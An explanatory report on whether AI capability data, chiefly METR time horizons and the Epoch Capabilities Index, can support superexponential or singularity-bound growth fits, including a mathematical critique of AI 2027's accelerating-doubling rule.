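# Superexponential fits to AI capability data, and whether the data can support them

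## What does it mean to grow faster than exponentially?

A quantity grows exponentially when every doubling takes the same time, and superexponentially when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Some forecasters think AI capabilities grow superexponentially, and a few have fitted curves that rise to infinity on a stated date. To judge such a curve, readers need to know how researchers measure capability and a little of the mathematics of growth.

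### Measuring a time horizon

Much of the argument concerns a measure called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The easiest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies thirtyfold.

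Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as human time increases, and Kwa and colleagues summarised that decline for each model with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

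p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The regression fits h and β to each model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls around h as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. It would have a 65% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 35% chance on two-hour tasks. Its chance would be 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found in real models.

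The procedure yields one number per model. METR plots these numbers against the models' release dates, using a logarithmic vertical axis on which each doubling takes up the same height. The original data ranged from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in 2025. A straight line fitted to these points gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

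The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon does not measure how long an AI system can work unattended, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Models can also complete tasks longer than their horizon. OpenAI's o3 succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours, so *METR Time Horizons*, a page on which the research organisation Epoch AI republishes the figures, is too loose in describing the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average over tasks on which a model's results vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, always failed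 about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR has since enlarged the task suite. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in the newer version, 29% of which use an expert's estimate in place of a measured human time. They point out that each time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement, and that another analysis of the same runs can improve on it. They also note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. Any trend on the plot, straight or curved, is therefore an empirical finding and not built into the method. However, the plot is least reliable at its upper end. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks, and the newest and most capable models are approaching that limit.

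### Three ways to grow

Mathematical models of AI progress often start from an equation that economists also use for the growth of technology. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, k is a positive constant, and the exponent r expresses how strongly present capability feeds further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of increase. The solution is the exponential A(t) = A₀e^(kt), in which A₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is always ln 2/k. If r lies between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential; r = ½, for instance, makes A grow as the square of time. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate of increase, and the solution is a hyperbola:

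A(t) = C/(t_s − t)^q, with q = 1/(r − 1)

As t approaches t_s, called the singularity date, the denominator shrinks to zero and A grows without bound. The exponent q is 1 when r = 2 and 1,000 when r = 1.001. In the second case, the curve looks like an exponential for a very long time before it visibly departs from one.

The double exponential, A(t) = A₀^(e^t) with A₀ above 1, eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but, unlike a hyperbola, has a finite value at every date. Its logarithm grows exponentially, so the number of digits in A, rather than A itself, doubles at roughly regular intervals.

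A logarithmic plot distinguishes the three if enough of the curve is visible. An exponential appears as a straight line. A double exponential bends upward because its logarithm is itself an exponential. A hyperbola also bends upward, and it becomes vertical at t_s. Two other shapes are also candidates for AI trends. A break in trend, which is a single change from one exponential rate to another, appears as two straight lines that meet at a corner. An S-curve starts out almost straight and then flattens towards a ceiling. The logistic equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K produces an S-curve because the subtracted term is negligible while A is small and stops growth when A reaches K.

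*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) accompanied AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In its superexponential case, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. To show how much this differs from exponential growth, the table applies the rule to a quantity whose first doubling takes six months and compares it with one that doubles every six months throughout. The last column gives the accelerating quantity divided by the steady one at the date in the column before it.

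| Doublings | Size (start = 1) | Steady: month reached | Accelerating: length of latest doubling (months) | Accelerating: month reached | Accelerating ÷ steady at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 4.4 | 20.6 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 3.9 | 24.6 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 | 3.5 | 28.1 | 2.5 |
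| 7 | 128 | 42 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 48 | 2.9 | 34.2 | 4.9 |

After almost a year, the two quantities differ by 7%. If they were time horizons, they would be about 60 and 64 minutes, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any single METR estimate. By the eighth doubling, the accelerating quantity is nearly five times as large as the other, a difference that careful observation would detect.

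The difference is harder to detect than this comparison suggests, because an observer doesn't know in advance that the steady doubling time is six months and will pick whichever rate fits the data. An exponential with a doubling time of about 5.2 months starts level with the accelerating series, meets it again at its fourth doubling, and never differs from it by more than 16% in between. The two eventually diverge without limit. The accelerating series' doubling times add up to 60 months, so it becomes infinite at the end of year five, when a quantity that doubles every six months has grown 1,024-fold.

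### When does a curve reach infinity?

Ord shows that a quantity's doubling time can keep shrinking without the quantity ever reaching infinity. Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth does reach infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1, but this isn't true of all faster-than-exponential growth.

He replaces the power of A with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to climb from A₀ to infinity. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. Adding up all the small gains gives the total:

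t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if this integral converges to a finite number. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay positive as A increases, because growth would otherwise stall. For f(A) = A^r, the integral converges exactly when r is above 1, which is the hyperbolic case.

When f(A) = A log A, growth is superexponential because the relative growth rate, f(A)/A = log A, rises without limit. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also rises without limit, so the solution is a double exponential that does not reach infinity in finite time. With the slightly faster-growing function A(log A)², the integral converges and the solution has a singularity.

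The same distinction appears in doubling times. Suppose the nth doubling takes 6/n months, so successive doublings take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on. This series completes eight doublings in just over 16 months, less than half the time the 10% rule needs, so it looks more explosive at first. But the sum of 6/n has no upper limit, so the series never reaches infinity at a finite date. By month 60, when the 10% rule reaches infinity, this series has completed just over 12,000 doublings.

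Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on how the doubling times shrink over the whole unlimited future, and no finite stretch of data covers that. Ord also concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, though he accepts that they count as some evidence. His example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is superexponential but has no singularity.

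*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might progress beyond human level, states that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. This is too narrow by Ord's test. A growth rate of f(A) = A(log A)² produces a curve that grows faster than any hyperbola, and f(A) = e^A produces one that grows more slowly than any hyperbola, but both curves reach infinity on a finite date.

The singularity date, t_s, is a property of the curve, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality some time before t_s, when a limit that the equation omits takes effect. Ord does not regard this as an objection to using hyperbolas. Exponentials describe the early growth of populations well although no population grows forever, and a hyperbola could likewise describe a long stretch of progress before it stops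 fitting.

"Superexponential" has no settled meaning. This report uses it for growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, which we can at least look for in data. Ord's stricter formal definition requires the quantity to eventually overtake every exponential. If the doubling time kept falling from six months towards three but never went below three, the growth would meet this report's definition but not Ord's.

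Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, uses the term differently, for growth with a positive third derivative, meaning that the quantity's acceleration is increasing. A plain exponential meets this definition, because the third derivative of e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is. So does t³, even though its doubling times get longer. Orban concedes that a positive third derivative does not guarantee that doubling times shrink. Evidence of superexponential growth in his sense is therefore not evidence against an ordinary exponential.

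### Fitting a curve and identifying its parameters

Fitting a curve to data means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers such as k and r, so that the curve passes as close to the points as possible. The remaining distance between a point and the curve is called a residual. The standard method chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of squared residuals. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) gives the common version, which divides each residual by the measurement error of its point so that imprecise points count for less. The analyst has to choose the functional form, or family of curves, before fitting. If that form is a hyperbola, the fit will produce a singularity date whatever the data, because every hyperbola has one.

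A model can fit the data with small residuals and still have the wrong parameters, because quite different sets of values may produce nearly the same curve over the period the data cover. This is the problem of identifiability. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free observations would fix its value. Practical identifiability is stricter, because it requires the actual data, which are noisy and limited in length, to fix the value too.

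Early data can leave the ceiling of an S-curve undetermined, either in principle or because the measurements are noisy. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling. Below that point the curves coincide, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements would not reveal the ceiling. For the ordinary logistic curve, three perfect measurements are enough in principle. But with a little noise, early data give a good estimate of the initial growth rate and very little information about the ceiling.

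Wieland and colleagues count parameters as practically identifiable when their confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with the data at a given level of confidence, are finite. But a finite interval can still be too wide to be useful. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) propose a graded measure, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end, so a score of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower end. One of their test cases is the growth equation above, which epidemiologists apply to the early phase of outbreaks with the exponent held between 0 and 1. They find that the range generally narrows as the series gets longer and tends to widen with noise.

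The most important parameter for superexponential growth is r. The 10% rule corresponds to an r of about 1.15, against 1 for an exponential, so an interval from 0.95 to 1.25 would leave open whether growth is slower than exponential, exponential or hyperbolic. Uncertainty in r is magnified in the singularity date, because the time left until t_s equals 1/(r − 1) divided by the current relative growth rate. For a quantity that now doubles every six months, an r of 1.15 puts the singularity just under five years away. At 1.10 it is a little over seven years away, at 1.05 it is more than fourteen, and at 1 there is no singularity. *Think Fast* (2026) also found this sensitivity in real data when it refitted a hyperbola to resampled AI time horizons, with the noise strongly affecting the singularity date.

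## Has AI progress sped up, and in which measurements?

Most measurements of AI capability show faster growth after 2024 than before it. Superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, would produce this speed-up, but so would a single break in trend, after which growth stays at a new, faster rate. Comparing one early period with one late period can't distinguish the two. At least a third period is needed to see whether growth sped up again.

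### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged task suite and published doubling times for three starting years. The table lists these doubling times with METR's confidence intervals, where available, and converts the newer figures into growth per year.

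| Models released since | Original suite, 170 tasks (days) | Enlarged suite, 228 tasks (days) | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The data in every row end in November 2025. Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 raises the growth rate from less than fourfold a year to seventeenfold. The later rows also use very few points, because only 11 of the 14 models were state of the art and some of those date from 2023. The 2019 row starts earlier only because METR added its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without retesting those models.

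A single change in growth rate can look like continuous acceleration when doubling times are estimated from successively later starting years. Take an invented series that doubles every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months from then to the end of 2025. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on a logarithmic plot gives a doubling time of 5.5 months from 2019, 3.5 months from 2023 and 3 months from 2024. The estimates shrink because each later starting year leaves out more of the slower growth.

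Fitting each year separately avoids this overlap but leaves even fewer models in each fit. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, compared with 210 days historically. METR's fit to the original suite for all models since 2024 gave 109 days once it included the releases of late 2025, although pooling the two years ought to give a figure between 135 and 185 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar rate of tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

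The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the enlarged suite shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days, even though most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new estimate lies within the old estimate's confidence interval, but a fifth of the apparent pace depended on which tasks METR included.

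### The March 2026 correction and the 16-hour ceiling

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regression, which had penalized large values of β, the steepness of a model's logistic curve. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which tended to make the 50% horizons of weak models too short and those of strong models too long, and so exaggerated growth. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the estimated horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. It also gives METR's corrected doubling time for models since 2023 as 129 days (interval 104 to 158), which is almost the same as the January figure.

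Other choices in the analysis could also change the newest results. METR tried several alternatives to the logistic curve and found that reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human completion times probably inflate the longest horizons too, because the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. One attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At a doubling time of 129 days, that difference is about three months of progress. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

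These errors are a bigger problem for curvature than for the average growth rate. A mistake that inflates every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up without bending it, but one that inflates only the newest horizons makes the end of the line steeper, which looks like acceleration. METR found that most of the reasonable changes it considered would lower recent 50% horizons, though usually not beyond their wide confidence intervals.

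The suite also has too few hard tasks for newer models. None takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. METR attached its warning about values above 16 hours when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot on May 8, 2026. In August it still listed no time horizon for three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The series therefore became sparse and unreliable in 2026, when a third period could have shown whether growth was still speeding up.

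On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

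A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the corrected fit's 129 days but within that fit's interval. It is longer than the 89 days that METR gave in January for models since 2024. METR also changed the tasks again, so even a real difference from the earlier figures could come from that change. These figures can be explained without a second speed-up in growth.

### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

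The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fits straight lines to the score itself rather than to its logarithm, so a constant gain in points per year is the counterpart of a constant doubling time.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The trend uses only the 17 that set a new record. Epoch compared a single straight line with two segments joined at a corner, trying 5,000 dates for the corner. The best fit put the corner at April 8, 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. In its summary, Epoch calls this a 90% acceleration and also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024.

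Two segments will always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Two segments scored better on both. When Epoch redrew the 17 points at random, with repeats allowed, two segments still scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other. The size and date of the break are much less certain. Epoch's 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

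Growth in Epoch's scores was also uneven before the corner. Only six of the 17 records date from that period. The record rose by nearly nine points with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and by another seven with GPT-4 a year later. Over the following 11 months it rose by less than one point. The slope of 8.3 therefore averages a period of fast growth and a period of almost none, and some of the later speed-up may be a recovery from that slow period. The scores are also imprecise, with an interval around GPT-4's 125.8 that runs from 114.6 to 132.7.

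Epoch AI did not test the two segments against a smoothly accelerating curve, but results from 2026 allow a rough check. The midpoints of the segments are about two years apart, so if the rate had climbed steadily from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, it would have increased by about 3.5 each year and reached 19 by early 2026. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The record rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

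Growth thus stayed close to its rate after the break, so it looks more like it sped up once than like it accelerated continuously. But the evidence is modest, because steady and rising growth would differ by only about four points over those 13 months, and the interval around the score of a single recent model, GPT-5.2, spans eight points.

The introduction of reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, could explain one abrupt change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends in four measures, mostly from 2023 onwards. Three of them sped up: the index, METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, and a composite of mathematics tests. Across these three, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three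 times as fast, so the trend breaks where one line gives way to the other, and growth is then steady again. For any one measure, however, several accelerating curves predicted later results about as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure showed no speed-up. It used WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no external tools. However, it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. Epoch also notes that the three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, so it is easier to train models on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to grade.

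### A second speed-up at Anthropic?

The best case for renewed acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR's main estimate, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

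That interval doesn't account for choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make growth in any later period look faster by comparison, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

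The evidence for a speed-up also depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's own estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

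The second speed-up, if it is real, weakens the case for a single break. Growth that sped up in 2024 and again in late 2025 could reflect two separate changes in method, but continuous acceleration would look much the same in data sampled this coarsely. The Epoch index, which covers all developers but only the models Epoch can test, shows no comparable second speed-up.

### Cyber tasks, research work and pretraining

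The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete. It revised its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded even the faster trend. Of the public series, this one looks most like continuing acceleration, because growth exceeded expectations twice. But the two later results could equally reflect a one-off jump, after which growth would return to its previous rate. Results from more models are needed to distinguish such a jump from a lasting increase in the growth rate.

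Results from everyday research work give a growth rate but don't show whether growth sped up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the middle of each range puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of around five months. This conversion is crude and uses only two dates. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% reliability, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply.

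OpenAI has also published a series of perplexity measurements for pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

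Taken at face value, the perplexity data show little change while the Epoch index's growth rate nearly doubled. Both series can be right, because the index also reflects training after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. But the speed-up occurs at very different dates in the two series, so a sudden change of slope in one measure does not establish when AI as a whole accelerated.

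### Why effective compute cannot show curvature

Some forecasters track the inputs to AI instead of test results. One such measure, effective compute, multiplies the computation used to train a model by the gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Both factors are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

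Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, so researchers estimate it. In the data accompanying its article on the 2024 speed-up, Epoch AI puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 6.6 × 10^25. That is a threefold increase in 29 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. But Epoch's ranges run from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and from 2 to 20 × 10^25 for GPT-5, so OpenAI could have used anywhere from about half to about 25 times as much computation for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.

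The growth rate also depends on which models are compared. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which implies that training compute grew nearly fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Epoch's compute estimate is the geometric mean of a low and a high case, based on different assumptions about the amount of reinforcement learning.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ even more. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold per year. An earlier estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations at small scale for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, added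 others from the literature, and could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold. They attribute most of the difference to innovations whose benefits grow with model size, which means that efficiency has no single value that applies at every scale.

Curvature is a change in the growth rate, so detecting it requires estimates for successive periods that are precise enough to compare. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the interval for efficiency gains from Ho and colleagues alone puts annual growth in effective compute between sevenfold and 21-fold. Efficiency gains could double their pace within that range undetected. This is a particular problem for the claimed speed-up at Anthropic, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the company's models are improving faster for a given amount of computation, the acceleration is in efficiency,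 the factor that researchers measure least well.

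## Why did AI 2027 assume superexponential growth, and does the assumption survive its critics?

The forecasters behind AI 2027 based their assumption of superexponential growth on judgment, not on a curve fitted to METR's time horizons. They considered it about as likely as exponential growth, wrote a simple rule for it, and applied the rule in some of their simulations. Critics attacked both the rule and the reasons for it. The forecasters have since conceded several errors and no longer claim that past data offer much support. Yet they now think superexponential growth is more likely than they did at first, because of arguments about what very long tasks require.

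### How the April 2025 model works

The model forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic define this as an AI system that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The simpler of their two methods, time-horizon extension, estimates how long METR's horizon will take to reach the length required for a superhuman coder.

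AI 2027 starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the first doubling time, it uses a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The median was a compromise between doubling times of seven months in METR's long-run trend, 3.5 months in METR's data since 2024, and 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark.

The required horizon was much less certain. Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, and Lifland at ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real work and timed with the best human coders, but he expected METR's tasks and timings to overstate what an AI system could do in practice. All these figures are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

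Each simulation then follows an exponential, superexponential or subexponential growth path. On the superexponential path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and on the subexponential path it takes 10% more. Lifland gave the three paths probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The model adds a median of four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have their best models before the public does. Many runs with randomly drawn inputs produce a distribution of dates.

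The last step accounts for AI systems speeding up AI research. Up to this point, the model measures time in months of progress at the 2024 pace. As AI systems improve, each calendar month brings more than one such month of progress. In Lifland's median case, algorithmic research speeds up from 1.1 times its 2024 pace to 8.5 times by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of all progress, and computing power, which AI assistance does not speed up, accounts for the other half. With these values, the wait for the superhuman coder shrinks to about 52% of its original length. The adjustment applies to all three paths, so even the one labelled exponential bends upward when plotted against calendar dates.

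### The closed form of the 10% rule

Lifland and Jurkovic described the 10% rule in words only. A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned it into an equation. Let T₀ be the first doubling time and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Successive doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and its first n terms add up to

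t = T₀[1 − (1 − a)^n]/a

As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take no longer than T₀/a. Solving for n and putting the result into H = H₀ · 2^n, where H₀ is the starting horizon, gives the horizon at any time t:

H(t) = H₀/(1 − t/t_s)^q, with t_s = T₀/a and q = ln 2/[−ln(1 − a)]

The rule is therefore a hyperbola with a singularity at t_s. For a = 0.1, the exponent q is about 6.6. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, t_s is 45 months, so a curve starting in April 2025 reaches the singularity in January 2029. The table shows how a 15-minute horizon grows under this rule and under steady doubling every 4.5 months, before any speed-up from AI research.

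| Doublings | Horizon in working time | 10% rule: month reached | 10% rule: length of next doubling (months) | Steady: month reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 15.5 | 3.0 | 18 |
| 8 | 64 hours | 25.6 | 1.9 | 36 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29.3 | 1.6 | 45 |
| 13 | about 1 year | 33.6 | 1.1 | 58.5 |
| 16 | about 8 years | 36.7 | 0.8 | 72 |
| 23 | about 1,050 years | 41.0 | 0.4 | 103.5 |
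| no limit | infinite | 45 | 0 | never |

The accelerating horizon becomes infinite in month 45, when the steady one has reached 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks. After that, the accelerating formula gives meaningless results, such as the complex number titotal got by entering a date in 2030.

Lifland's ten-year requirement is just over 16 doublings from 15 minutes. The 10% rule covers that distance in 37 months and steady doubling in 73. The research speed-up then shortens both times. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that with every input at its median, the April 2025 model gives January 2027 on the superexponential path and September 2028 on the exponential one. The choice of path moves the forecast by 20 months, compared with 36 before the speed-up.

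### Why the authors expected doublings to get easier

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for assuming superexponential growth. The time horizons METR measured had recently been doubling about twice as fast as over the long run. And for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a month has about 21 working days, the later step takes about 63% as long as the earlier one. They admitted that the intuition about people might not carry over to AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

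titotal doubted the intuition even for people. An amateur who follows tutorials and copies code can often finish a week-long job, whereas a year-long project needs someone with years of experience. The difference could be greater for language models, because they learn from examples and far fewer examples exist of long tasks than of short ones.

In titotal's view, the recent data were also weak evidence, because the faster rate could be a new exponential trend or a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. The AI Futures Project has largely accepted this point. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in late 2025, relies on conceptual arguments instead of treating the speed-up as strong evidence.

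Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave two reasons for discounting the speed-up when the AI Futures Project released its new model. First, progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, although he did not expect superexponential growth on them. Second, companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning from 2024, but they cannot sustain that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. He still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the horizon had begun growing toward infinity.

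AI 2027 also initially suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and that allowing for this would make the trend more superexponential. This argument was mistaken because a shrinking delay brings release dates closer together, which makes public progress look faster than progress inside the companies. titotal pointed this out, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

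### The argument from infinite horizons

The authors now rely most on an argument that Kwa and colleagues made in METR's original paper. Suppose an AI system can do every task that human experts can, however long, with a success rate of at least 80%. Its 80% horizon is then infinite, because its success rate never falls below 80%. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if companies can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

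In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this argument without endorsing it. METR measures absolute success rates, which tend to fall as tasks get longer, for people as well as for AI. A system could be better than people at every task length and still succeed less than 80% of the time on very long tasks.

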